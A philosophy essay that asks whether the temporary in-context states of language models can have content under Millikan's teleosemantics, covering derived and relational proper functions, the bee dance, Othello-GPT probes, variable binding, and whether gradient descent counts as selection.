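# Can representations formed during in-context learning inherit their content? Millikan's derived and relational proper functions applied to language models

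## Why is it hard to say what a model's in-context states mean?

Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories about content, which is what a representation is about or says, and so what determines when it is true or false. On these theories, a representation gets its content from the functions of the mechanisms that make and use it, and most versions trace those functions to a history of selection. Philosophers developed the approach in the 1980s with animals and people in mind, and some have since applied it to large language models. It suits parts of a language model fairly well, because training shapes the model through a very long series of small corrections, which can be regarded as selection. It suits the temporary states a model builds while processing a particular text much less well, because those states did not exist during training.

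### Weights, activations and in-context learning

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a numeral or a punctuation mark. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) give the example "The cat sat on the", for which "mat", "banana" and "aardvark" each receive some probability. To produce a longer passage, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The context is the text that the model processes in one run, including the prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

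Most current models share a design called the transformer. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, which at first carries information only about that token. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens into the list for the current one, so the list for "sat" may then include the information that "cat" came just before it. A second mechanism then refines each list. The model computes its prediction from the final list for the last token.

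A language model's activations are the lists of numbers that pass through its layers, and its weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the lists it receives. Training sets the weights. The developers feed the model the opening of an existing text, compare its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. They usually add a second phase, which uses ratings by people or other AI systems to make the model more likely to give answers the raters prefer. The weights stay the same after training, but the model computes new activations for each context and does not keep them afterwards.

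A model can get better at a task from material in its context, which is called in-context learning. For example, given "hello" paired with "bonjour", "thank you" paired with "merci" and then "goodbye" on its own, a competent model continues in French. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines the term broadly, as the use of earlier parts of a sequence to support later predictions, where the ability to do so comes from training on many sequences. Under this definition, even working out what a pronoun refers to counts, as does picking up a property that the text has just given to something new.

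A language model given the prompt "blick = 7, dax = 4, print(blick)" should answer 7. The names are made up, so nothing in the training data settles which number belongs to which name, and if the two numbers were swapped, the right answer would be 4. To answer both versions correctly, the model must have some internal activity that differs between them and leads to 7 in one and 4 in the other. Such a pattern of activity, built during one context and lost afterwards, is an in-context state.

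Linking a name to a value in this way is called variable binding. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on a harder version of the task, using 17-line programs in which a variable might get its value through a chain of up to four assignments. The model reached over 99.9% accuracy on programs that were not in its training data. When they replaced some of its activations with those from a program with a different number at the root of the chain, the answer could change to that number, which showed where in the network the value was carried. But the variables were single letters and the values single digits, so there were only 260 possible pairs, and training must have covered practically all of them many times. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can acquire a general mechanism for binding,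 but it provides little evidence about names as unfamiliar as "blick".

### Why correlation does not give content

According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), the common feature of all representations is that they have truth conditions. The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" is true if he did and false if he did not, and the same goes for the thought. But sentences are made of sound waves or ink, and thoughts are (presumably) arrangements of brain cells, so it is puzzling how they can have truth conditions. Speakers' interpretations partly explain what a sentence means, but those interpretations are themselves mental states whose content also needs explaining.

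An obvious way to explain what a state means is by what it correlates with, but the crudest version of this idea cannot account for mistakes. Smoke carries information about fire because the two occur together, so perhaps a brain state means *cat* because cats cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the crude version, on which a state represents that a cat is present if and only if, whenever a state of that type occurs, a cat's presence has caused it. Suppose Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat. Because a fox caused her state, the theory must give it a content something like *a cat or a small fox is present*, which is true. The same reasoning turns every other apparent error into a true representation. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this difficulty in the 1980s, called it the disjunction problem.

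The same thing happens with blick. Suppose a later line in a longer prompt changes blick to 9, but the model misses the change and prints 7, with the same internal pattern as before. The pattern now seems wrong, but a theory based on correlation alone can equally well say that its content is *blick is 7, or was 7 until a later line changed it*. The pattern also correlates with other facts, such as that a 7 follows the first equals sign, or that the model is about to print 7. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise the disjunction problem against a much broader claim, that large models are converging on a single representation of reality. The evidence for that claim is that different models have similar activations, which in their view cannot explain why a state represents one thing and not another.

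Teleosemantics uses functions to account for error. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a damaged gland keeps that function even if it secretes none. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau explain that a thing's function depends on what earlier things of its type did that led to their selection, while its ability to perform that function depends on how it is built now. If a thing's function were whatever it does at present, a damaged gland would not be failing to perform its function.

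Papineau uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys to show how content follows. The monkeys have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Looking up helps when there is an eagle about, and these occasions explain why the call and the response have lasted. So the call means *eagle*. Papineau then supposes, without claiming it is true, that vervets are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. Those calls would be false, but the call would still mean *eagle* however many there were, because looking up at a cloud brings no benefit. Here the monkey that calls is the producer of the representation and the monkey that looks up is the consumer, terms Papineau takes from Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of the approach. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system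 that controls its movements.

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself, which would talk and act as he did. The standard theory bases functions on history, and this "Swampman" has no ancestors and no past, so its parts have no functions and its brain states have no content. Many people find this very hard to accept. A few theorists have responded by defining functions without reference to history, but *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* puts the "overwhelming majority" of teleosemanticists on the historical side.

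### The puzzle

Applied to the blick prompt, the standard theory seems to lead to the following argument.

1. A state has content only if it has a function.
2. A thing has a function only if it has a history of selection.
3. The state that links blick to 7 has no history of selection. The model built it while processing this prompt and will lose it at the end of the run.
4. So the state that links blick to 7 has no content. It does not represent that blick is 7, and it could not be mistaken about it either.

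Philosophers have raised this objection about human thought since the 1980s, and Roloff lists several of them in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. People think about democracy, microwave ovens and celebrities, and evolution cannot have selected any mechanism for dealing with those. If content needs a history of selection, it is hard to see where such thoughts get their content.

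Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model's training is a history of selection. Weight settings that reduce prediction error survive, much as traits that help an organism do, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it unimportant that training changes the weights in a definite direction whereas mutation is random. Even if they are right, their argument gives functions to the weights, whereas the states they take to have truth conditions are the activations, which they describe as temporary and distinct from the weights. The activations would have to get their functions from the weights, and it is far from obvious how a state could do so when it first arose a moment ago, in response to a name that may not have appeared in the model's training data.

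Others doubt that a lack of prior history prevents these states from having content. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports a suggestion by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that a model may gain world-directed functions on the fly from material in its context. Garson and Papineau, writing about brains, broaden selection to include the survival of some neural connections over others within an individual's lifetime. Millikan keeps the original notion of selection but questions premise 2, which does not specify *whose* history has to contain the selection. On her theory, a new item can have a function derived from the mechanism that produced it.

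### Three kinds of novelty

How much force the argument has depends on what exactly is new in an in-context state, and three examples differ on this point.

Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on bare lists of moves from Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), the model had eight layers and was trained on 20 million games, with no information about the rules or even the existence of a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate some feature, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives their error rate as 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same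 probes on a network with random weights.

A powerful enough probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, in which case its success would show nothing about the model. Two further findings make this unlikely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Li and colleagues altered the activations to change one piece on the decoded board, the model went on to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler, linear probe can decode the board if it sorts the squares into *mine* and *yours* instead of black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured both codings again on the released model. The linear probe was right about 99% of the time for mine, yours and empty, but only about 74% of the time for black, white and empty, which is less accurate than recording each piece's original colour and ignoring later flips.

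In a given game, Othello-GPT may well reach a position that never came up in training, but it represents that position with a code it learned in training. The same direction in its activations corresponds to "my piece on this square" from game to game. Similarly, a thermometer can show a temperature it has never shown before.

With blick, the link between name and value is also new. Training may have fixed a pattern for the numeral 7, and perhaps a general way of attaching values to names, but it cannot have fixed that this name goes with this value. Experimenters often use more everyday versions of the task, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), or boxes containing different kinds of fruit in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

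In the remaining example, even the code looks new. Park and colleagues, in *ICLR* (2025), arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid, and gave a model only a long sequence of the words visited on a random walk between neighbours. With enough of this context, the model's activations for the words came to mirror the layout of the grid, though *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models often cannot use such maps flexibly. Training gave "apple" a pattern that suits a fruit, but it is very unlikely to have placed the word next to "sand".

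So the claim that an in-context state has no history of selection looks weakest for Othello, where we can identify a code that training favoured. It looks strongest for the grid of words, and the blick prompt falls somewhere in between.

### Reading a state as true or false

The puzzle matters in practice because researchers who look inside models routinely describe what they find in terms of content, saying that a model represents the board or has stored a value for a variable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that this work needs a theory of what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. It illustrates the problem with Harding's argument that one established technique for removing information from activations cannot separate the content a researcher has in mind from other content that happens to accompany it.

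Goldstein and Levinstein treat internal states with truth conditions as a first step towards beliefs. Whether AI systems have beliefs and goals matters to them partly because much of the discussion of AI safety assumes that they do. Much of what a model handles in ordinary use exists only in its context, such as the names in a contract or the values in somebody's program. If in-context states have no content, a model can get such things wrong internally only in a loose sense, and strictly only its printed answer can be wrong.

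The imagined model missed the change of blick from 7 to 9. Someone who inspects its activations and finds the pattern that usually goes with 7 could say that the model has a false record of blick's current value. They could also say that it has a true record of the first value and looked up the wrong thing, or that the pattern is neither true nor false and merely caused a wrong answer. A probe would output "7" under all three descriptions, so choosing between them requires an account of what the pattern is for.

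## What are relational, adapted and derived proper functions?

Millikan set out her theory of "proper functions" in the first two chapters of *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In *Biofunctions* (2002) she explains that "proper" has the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and does not imply approval. She also says that she never meant this technical term to capture how biologists, or anyone else, use the word "function". She defends it by pointing to what it helps to explain.

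Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a short version of the definition, which she describes as very rough. An item has F as a proper function if one of two conditions holds:

1. The item is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed F, and it exists partly because they did so.
2. The item is the product of an earlier device that, in its circumstances, had F as a proper function, and that normally brings F about by producing an item like this one.

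The state that links blick to 7 does not seem to be a copy of any earlier state, so it could get a function only through the second condition. That condition requires a device that already has a function. The device may get its function from yet another device, but the chain has to end in something that meets the first condition, which involves copying.

### Families and direct functions

In Millikan's 1984 book, one thing is a reproduction of another, roughly, if it shares some feature with the original and a difference in the original would have led to a corresponding difference in it. A photocopy of a letter meets this condition, but a pebble that happens to have the same shape as another does not. Millikan calls a group of things descended by copying from a common original a reproductively established family.

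Genes form such families directly, but hearts do not. A surgical scar on a woman's heart does not appear on the hearts of her later children, so their hearts are not copies of hers. Millikan therefore adds higher-order families, whose members resemble one another because members of a simpler family have the function of producing them. Hearts belong to a higher-order family because copied genes produce them. The mechanism that rearranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin, her best-known example, also belongs to one.

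A direct proper function of an item is an effect that earlier members of its family had and that helps to explain why the family survived. On the usual story, pigment mechanisms hid chameleons from predators, and this is partly why chameleons still have them. So hiding the chameleon is a direct proper function of the mechanism. (Roloff notes that chameleons may in fact change colour partly to signal to one another, and uses the camouflage story only as an illustration.)

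Millikan counts an effect as a trait's proper function only if the trait's lineage survived because having the trait correlated with producing the effect. A correlation needs cases without the trait as well as cases with it, so selection must have favoured the trait over actual competitors. This requirement excludes cycles such as the one between clouds and rain. Rain evaporates and forms new clouds, so today's clouds exist partly because earlier clouds produced rain, but making rain is not a purpose of clouds.

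How often an item performs its function matters much less. Millikan's *Explanation in Biopsychology* uses the example of babies' reputed ability to go into a kind of hibernation when they fall into very cold water. This can save very few lives, but if it saved enough in the past to establish the genes, saving lives is its function. If it arose only as a by-product of other traits that selection favoured, it has no function. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, for the way items of a type performed their function on the past occasions that explain their survival. Little fish usually get eaten by bigger fish, but this is not Normal in her sense.

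In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, Millikan rejects some readers' view that this history is always a history of genes. In her 1989 paper, she counts learned behaviour, customs, words and tools among the things that have proper functions. A language model has no genes, so applying the theory to one depends on this wider reading.

### Relational functions

A relational proper function is a function of producing something that stands in a certain relation to something else. The chameleon's pigment mechanism, for example, has the function of making the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. Turning green helped some of the chameleon's ancestors some of the time, and turning brown helped others. On all the successful occasions the mechanism made the skin match the chameleon's surroundings, so its direct function is to produce that match rather than to turn the skin green.

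Relational functions are ordinary direct functions, with an ordinary history of selection. A mechanism that matches an animal's skin to its background can have the function of producing that match even though it changes only the skin. Millikan points out that producing something always starts from existing conditions, as when someone carves a spoon from a piece of wood. Other animals achieve the same match by moving to a background that suits their colour.

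Millikan gives the mechanism one function rather than a separate function for each colour, because her rule is to describe functions, and the way items perform them, in the most general terms that fit. An adding machine may return 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on another, but both times it does the same thing, which is to add the numbers entered. She takes another example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Fruit flies that live under heat stress for many generations develop thicker skins, which would also protect them from cold. Sober and Millikan both take the skins' function to be insulation, not just protection from heat, because the same principle explains how the skins work in both conditions.

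A footnote in *Biofunctions* describes an exception, an adding machine that contains a huge chart with every sum worked out in advance. No general principle would explain its answers, so a relational description of how it adds would be wrong. The same could be true of a language model, which can sometimes give the right answer only because it has memorised the case.

### Adaptors, adapted functions and adapted devices

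Suppose the chameleon is now sitting on a green leaf. Millikan calls the leaf the adaptor, the particular thing to which the relational function directs the mechanism on this occasion. Given this adaptor, the mechanism has the function of turning the skin green, which Millikan calls an adapted proper function. ("Adapted" here does not refer to evolutionary adaptation.) It is an "iffy" function, in her phrase, which the mechanism has only while the chameleon is on something green.

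An adapted function can be completely new. Millikan's example is a copying machine, whose relational function is to produce something that matches whatever is in its feeder. If somebody puts in a pattern nobody has drawn before, the machine has the adapted function of producing that pattern. It may be the first copying machine ever to have that function, although the relational function it comes from is as old as copying machines.

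The product of carrying out an adapted function is an adapted device. Here it is the green skin, not the colour green as such. The skin is an adapted device only if the right mechanism produced it in the right circumstances. If a child painted a brown chameleon green, the paint might match the leaf perfectly but would not be an adapted device of the pigment mechanism.

### Derived functions

The green skin has no direct proper function, at least when we describe it as green. Earlier skins with exactly this pattern may never have existed, and if they did, this skin is not a copy of them. But the mechanism hides the chameleon by making its skin match the leaf, and this time it did so by turning the skin green. Hiding the chameleon is therefore also a function of the green skin. Millikan calls a function that a product gets from its producer in this way a derived proper function.

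Roloff's paper, which appeared in the journal *Synthese* in 2025, gives an exact definition. A product *m\** has an effect F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

1. its producer *m* has both F1 and F2 as proper functions;
2. *m* performs F2 by first performing F1, so F2 is the more distant of the two functions;
3. *m* produced *m\** in a way that at least approximates to the Normal explanation of how *m* performs F1.

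In the chameleon's case, *m* is the pigment mechanism, *m\** is the green skin, F1 is making the skin match the background, and F2 is hiding the chameleon from predators.

The word "approximates" in the third condition allows for failures. If only perfectly made products had derived functions, a badly matched skin would not have the function of hiding the chameleon, so it could not fail to perform that function. For Millikan, beliefs are also adapted devices, so under a stricter condition all beliefs would be true.

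The second condition determines which of the producer's functions the product inherits. In Millikan's words, these functions "lie beyond" the production of the device. The green skin inherits only the functions that the mechanism goes on to perform by means of it. It does not inherit the function of making the skin green, since it plays no part in its own production.

This also rules out functions that the producer performs by other means. Roloff mentions waterfowl feathers, which keep the birds warm and also trap air that keeps them afloat, and blood, which carries oxygen, nutrients and hormones. None of these functions is performed through another. Suppose the chameleon's pigment mechanism also had the function of producing bright colours to warn off rivals. The dull green skin on the leaf would not then have the function of warning off rivals, because the mechanism does that by producing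 other colours.

*Biofunctions* uses a general principle to explain why a product inherits functions from the mechanism that makes it. If a trait has the function of producing one effect, which produces a second, and so on, then each stage has the function of producing the next. The chameleon's green skin is one stage in a series that starts with the mechanism and ends with the chameleon not being eaten.

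The principle presupposes that a trait can have distant functions as well as immediate ones. *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions* denies this, arguing that the distant effects biologists usually describe as functions are only benefits that normally accompany the performance of a function. The pigment mechanism would then have the function of producing a match, and the chameleon's escape would be only a benefit. The green skin could therefore inherit no function beyond the match.

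The paper acknowledges that almost every theorist who has examined the question closely disagrees with it. Millikan thinks that most biological traits have many functions, some immediate and some more remote, and that there is no such thing as *the* function of a trait. Her view seems to fit evolutionary history better, because the chameleon's color-changing mechanism would not have survived if matching the background had never hidden the animal. But anyone who accepts only immediate functions needs another account of new products.

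Millikan also warns against thinking of a derived function as something the product has on its own. A chameleon's green skin hides it by matching a green background, and brown skin hides it just as well on a brown log. In her words, derived functions are "fragments torn from the same old relational functions operating in new contexts".

### The bee dance, step by step

Millikan's other standard example, the honeybee's "waggle dance", has a derived function like the chameleon's skin, but unlike the skin it also represents something. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and repeatedly runs in a line while shaking her body. The angle and length of the run vary with the direction and distance of the nectar, and the other bees fly off accordingly.

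Suppose the nectar is to the southeast. Following Roloff, we can set out the functions of the mechanism in the bee that makes the dance, and of the dance itself:

| Dance-making mechanism, on every occasion | Dance-making mechanism, on this occasion | This particular dance |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a dance that stands in a fixed relation to the position of the nectar | Produce this particular dance | No inherited function, because the dance does not produce itself |
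| Make the other bees fly towards the nectar | Make the other bees fly southeast | Make the other bees fly southeast |
| Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar |

The first two functions in the left-hand column are relational, so they require different things on different occasions. The third, bringing in nectar, is not relational and stays the same. The mechanism produces a dance, which makes the bees fly towards the nectar and bring it in. The dance inherits only the second and third functions, because the first is its own production. Roloff describes bringing in nectar as derived but not adapted, whereas Millikan says in *Biofunctions* that all derived functions are adapted, though this seems to be mainly a difference in classification.

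Perhaps no bee of this lineage has ever danced this exact dance, because there was never any nectar in this exact direction. Millikan argues that the dance can still have a function, even though selection cannot have favoured this exact dance, because it is new only when described by its angle. Described more generally, it does what all successful dances of the species have done, which is to send bees off in a direction that bears a fixed relation to the dance's form. The dance therefore also has a direct function, a relational one, as a member of the family of dances. When we name the particular direction, we get the derived function in the table.

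The mechanism can perform these functions only if other bees watch the dance. Millikan treats the presence of working fellow bees as a historically Normal condition for the mechanism's success. Their role matters even more when we ask what the dance means.

### How content follows from function

We would like to say that the dance means there is nectar to the southeast, but its function of sending bees southeast is not enough to explain this. Many things, such as the chameleon's skin, have functions without having content, and a kick changes a ball's direction without conveying any content to it.

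Bees that watch a dance have mechanisms, called consumers, that turn the angle of the dance into a direction of flight. The proper function of these consumers is to get the bees to nectar. To find out what the dance represents, we ask how earlier consumers got bees to nectar on the occasions that led to this kind of consumer surviving. The explanation has to mention that there was nectar at the place to which the dance corresponded. Millikan calls such an explanation a Normal explanation, and the conditions it has to mention Normal conditions. The content of the dance is the Normal condition to which it corresponds, for example that there is nectar to the southeast. If there is no nectar there, the dance is false.

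A device can achieve its purpose even when a Normal condition does not hold. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, imagines someone who sees a bright green chameleon on a brown log and moves it onto grass. The skin has then helped the chameleon escape predators, but in an unusual way, and the Normal condition was still that the skin match the log. Similarly, the bees might set off southeast, find nothing there, and come across flowers by luck on the way. The dance would have led them to nectar, but it would still have been false.

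Most Normal conditions, though, are not part of the content. The bees could not have reached the nectar without oxygen, but the dance is not about oxygen. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, explain how Millikan's theory excludes it, using beavers, which slap their tails on the water as an alarm signal. The time and place of a slap correspond to the time and place of danger, but nothing about a slap varies with the supply of oxygen. For Millikan, a representation always belongs to a system in which differences between representations correspond to differences in the world, and a "mapping rule" specifies how. The correct rule is the one that explains how the representations succeeded in the past. A mathematician could pair the dances with the positions of nectar in countless ways, but only one pairing explains how the bees found it.

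The mapping rule determines much of the content of a new representation. Kingsbury argues that derived functions explain only part of that content. On Millikan's theory, the mechanisms that form beliefs have the function of producing beliefs that lead to further beliefs and to the satisfaction of desires, and each belief inherits this function. But a belief about rain and a belief about coffee inherit the same broad function, so we need the rule that relates beliefs to states of affairs to explain why they are about different things.

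Kingsbury gives the example of being the first person ever to believe that there is play-dough stuck to her computer mouse. This belief has a place in a system that includes other beliefs about play-dough, about computer mice and about one thing being stuck to another. The state of affairs it represents has a corresponding place among other states of affairs. The rule that made such beliefs useful in the past also covers combinations that nobody has believed before, so the new belief has a definite content from the start.

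Showing that a new state has content therefore requires identifying a consumer that uses the state and a rule of correspondence that explains the consumer's past successes, as well as a producer with a function.

### Is the machinery ad hoc?

Justin Garson accepts that derived functions can do what Millikan wants them to do. But in a 2019 book on biological functions, which Roloff quotes at length, he objects that Millikan first denies direct functions to anything that is not a reproduction, then adds a further distinction to give such things "functions of a lesser rank". He would prefer the core theory to cover these cases without that distinction. His own version allows persistence functions, which a thing can have without being copied, because its effects explain its survival.

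Roloff replies that the extra terms do not add anything to the theory. A mechanism that makes skin match its background has a relational function, whether or not we find that elegant. If a chameleon with such a mechanism sits on a green leaf, the mechanism should turn the skin green, and "adapted function" is a label for this fact. Millikan had already made much the same point in *Biofunctions*, where she writes that her terminology "adds nothing to the original definition" and is only an easier way to talk about complicated relational processes. Roloff adds that persistence functions would sometimes be relational, in which case Garson's theory would need the same vocabulary.

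Adapted functions are hard to dispute, because they just describe the same function of the same mechanism in more specific terms. The step to derived functions is larger, because it assigns a function to the skin as well as to the mechanism. Someone could agree with everything Roloff says about the mechanism and still regard the skin as merely a means that the mechanism uses. The step is justified by Millikan's principle that each stage in a series has the function of bringing about the next. The principle is plausible, and it is not specially designed for new items, since it also applies to the familiar stages by which hearts and blood vessels supply the body with oxygen. But it is a further commitment, and it matters for content because, on this theory, we want to describe the state itself as true or false.

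### One kind of function or two?

A related objection is that Millikan uses one term for two different things. Roloff finds this objection in Beth Preston's "Why is a Wing Like a Spoon?" (1998) and a more recent version in Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* (2024). According to Capraru, direct functions depend on histories of natural selection, whereas derived functions result from what some nearby mechanism does. He concludes that, strictly, there are no proper functions, only direct functions and derived ones. He aims for a single-clause analysis that works equally well for functions that come from evolution and those that come from human intentions.

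Capraru considers whether relational functions could unite the two kinds. Perhaps chameleons reproduce the match between skin and background, so that the new green skin belongs to an old lineage after all. He rejects this because it does not work for something as simple as a pen. When a pen leaves the factory, it does not match anything in particular, and a stranger may use it decades later.

Roloff thinks this asks for the wrong sort of unity. Some things, such as hammers, pens and hearts, have the function of producing the same effect each time. Others, such as cameras and blood pressure gauges, have the function of producing something that depends on what is in front of them or attached to them. There is no reason for all functions to be of one sort. It would also be a mistake to give new products the same kind of function as their producers, because direct functions come from a thing's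 own history of selection and a new product has none.

A more reasonable demand is to explain why direct and derived functions are both *functions*. Roloff's explanation is that both depend on the same history. The green skin's function of hiding the chameleon comes from the selection of pigment mechanisms and from this chameleon being on a leaf.

Millikan's 1989 definition has two clauses, but that does not show that her theory is about two things. The definition is recursive, like the definition of an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor, which gives "ancestor" a single sense. Capraru may still have good reasons to want a simpler theory, particularly for tools.

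### New contents such as "democracy"

The remaining objection is that the theory is too weak. Roloff traces the worry about "democracy" to Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992), and Garson raises versions of it in his book and in a more moderate paper with Papineau. In the paper, they question the use of derived functions to explain the products of learning, but not the existence of derived functions.

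Garson allows that derived functions help to explain how a bee can indicate a place that no bee has indicated before. But he attributes this to the bee's ability to vary components of the dance, such as its time, place, angle and speed. He argues that derived functions, like compositionality, can only produce new messages from familiar parts. On his view, they cannot explain how we come to represent communism or a scanner with an automatic paper feed.

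Roloff replies that this limit is specific to bees and does not apply to derived functions in general. The dance has the fixed function of indicating where nectar is, so no dance can be about communism. Other mechanisms may have much more flexible relational functions. Roloff suggests it is plausible that people have mechanisms whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered, and that the concept then collects and stores information about that thing. When somebody first hears about democracy, democracy is the adaptor. Although our ancestors needed no mechanism specifically for democracy, the general mechanism then has the adapted function of forming a concept of democracy, and the concept has the derived function of gathering information about democracies.

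Millikan gives simpler examples of this kind of learning. Ducklings have a mechanism that imprints their mother's appearance on them. If a duckling's mother is called Sabatha, its memory has the function of helping it recognise Sabatha, and if it has no older siblings, perhaps nothing has had that function before. Baby sea otters learn to eat what their mothers eat. If an otter's mother eats sea urchins, it acquires a state with the derived function of getting it to collect and eat sea urchins. If she eats abalones, it acquires a different state. Garson and Papineau accept a similar account of classical conditioning, in which, for example, a dog comes to associate a bell with food. They think its products have derived functions because conditioning has the function of representing whatever regularities an animal meets. Roloff is surprised, with some justification, that Garson still thinks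 derived functions are so limited.

Millikan adds that these steps can build on one another. A mechanism with a relational function may produce something that itself has a relational function, which may in turn produce something else. For example, some mechanisms form concepts that belief-forming mechanisms can then use. She sets no limit on the number of steps, and thinks that items that look entirely new may still have only derived functions.

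Kingsbury and Roloff are dealing with different kinds of novelty, though. The belief about play-dough and the computer mouse is a new combination of concepts that the believer already has, which is the kind of novelty Garson says Millikan can explain. "Democracy" is a new concept, and there the case rests on Roloff's flexible mechanisms. The examples of ducklings and sea otters make such mechanisms credible, but we learn little from them about how the more flexible ones would work. A child who first hears about democracy at school encounters a word, a teacher and perhaps a picture of a parliament, and something has to make democracy the adaptor rather than the word or the parliament. Roloff says that the adaptor is whatever the person has just experienced, which does not settle this, and notes that there is no space in the paper to explain how whole representations get their content. So the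 argument shows that a new concept *can* inherit a function concerning something new, but which thing it concerns will depend on the details of the mechanism.

Roloff also concedes that a mechanism can only pass on a function it has. Suppose a mutation gives a lizard the first colour-matching skin in its lineage. Its pigment mechanism has no function yet, because it has no history of selection, so the lizard's green skin has no derived function either, however well it hides the lizard. Garson's broader theory would not give it one, since it also requires earlier selection, though it counts selection in which things survive without being copied. Millikan accepts the same consequence for accidental duplicates like Swampman, whose scratching of an itch has no proper function. Similarly, if a transformer with random, untrained weights happened to build a state that linked blick to 7, and even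 printed the right answer, that state would not have inherited anything.

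## Does training give the mechanisms behind in-context learning a function to pass on?

Training may supply the history that a transformer with random weights lacks, but only if training is a kind of selection and the mechanisms that build in-context states were selected because of what they do with the context.

Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as selection and give each configuration of weights the function of reducing prediction error. This may be true, but it is a little like saying that every organ has the function of keeping the animal alive, which does not distinguish hearts from kidneys. A state that inherited only this function would have the same function as every other state in the model. We also need to know what each mechanism did that led training to favour it.

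### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

The method behind the small corrections of training is called gradient descent. After each batch of text, the training program computes the loss, a number that is higher the less probable the model made the tokens that actually came next. For each weight, the program then works out how the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

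new weight = old weight − η × (rate at which the loss rises as this weight increases)

Here η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Real training programs repeat some refined version of this rule many times.

Goldstein and Levinstein set aside the difference between random mutations and directed weight changes because, in their view, both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) restates Millikan's requirement that a trait lasted because it correlated with an effect. This requirement seems to support Goldstein and Levinstein, since it does not concern how variants arise. If a plant breeder could order useful mutations from a catalogue and kept only the plants in which they worked, the new traits would have functions, just as traits produced by ordinary breeding do.

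A difference in timing seems more serious. Gradient descent changes a weight before the change has improved any predictions. It estimates what a slightly different weight would do on one batch of text, whereas Millikan's requirement concerns what an item's ancestors actually did. A single step of training therefore probably gives nothing a function. But later steps will tend to reverse a change that helped only with the batch that prompted it, so the final weights depend on how earlier, similar weights affected predictions over a large amount of text. The competitors without the trait would then have to be earlier versions of the same network, which are unusual competitors but did predict less well.

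In one respect, gradient descent discriminates more finely than natural selection. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Gradient descent computes a separate adjustment for every weight, and in its simplest form it leaves a weight alone if changing it would make no difference to the loss. By-products can still arise, because changing one weight may have two effects, only one of which improves predictions.

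### Copying and persistence

Millikan's definition also requires a family of copied items, and it is not obvious that training copies anything, because the same network persists throughout and only its weights change.

Taken literally, Millikan's notion of reproduction may cover this case. Each weight resembles its own value one step earlier, and a different earlier value would have led to a different later one. But something similar is true of the Earth's orbit. Roloff quotes Millikan's remark that if the Earth had been in a different place last year, with a different velocity, this would have "reproduced itself this year". She excludes the orbit by requiring selection as well as reproduction. A weight has something like selection in its history, so it may literally meet both requirements. But if persistence is enough for copying, it is hard to see why a theory of functions should require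 copying at all.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of reproduction. On his theory, a trait's function is any activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or its differential retention within a population. An item has a function of the second kind, a persistence function, if some effect it had made it outlast alternatives in the same population, even if it never copied itself.

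Garson's main examples are synapses, the connections between brain cells. In his 2019 book, which Roloff quotes, he imagines an octopus with a neuron that responds to crabs and connects to two others, one that triggers attack and one that triggers retreat. At first the two connections are equally strong. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab hurts it, and pain signals inhibit the connection to attack. The connection to retreat survives, and on Garson's account its function is to cause retreat from crabs. Gradient descent similarly strengthens some of a network's connections and weakens others according to how its predictions turned out.

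Garson defends the broader theory by arguing that it does everything the narrower one does. It distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses, explains why a trait is there, and allows a trait to have a function it cannot currently perform. He adds that defenders of the narrower theory already count trial-and-error learning as a source of functions. Millikan does so because, she says, an animal copies its earlier, rewarded behaviour, and Garson cites similar views from William Wimsatt, David Papineau, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths. But it is at least as natural to say that the animal keeps one disposition and loses others, in which case the narrower theory would not cover a standard example of learning.

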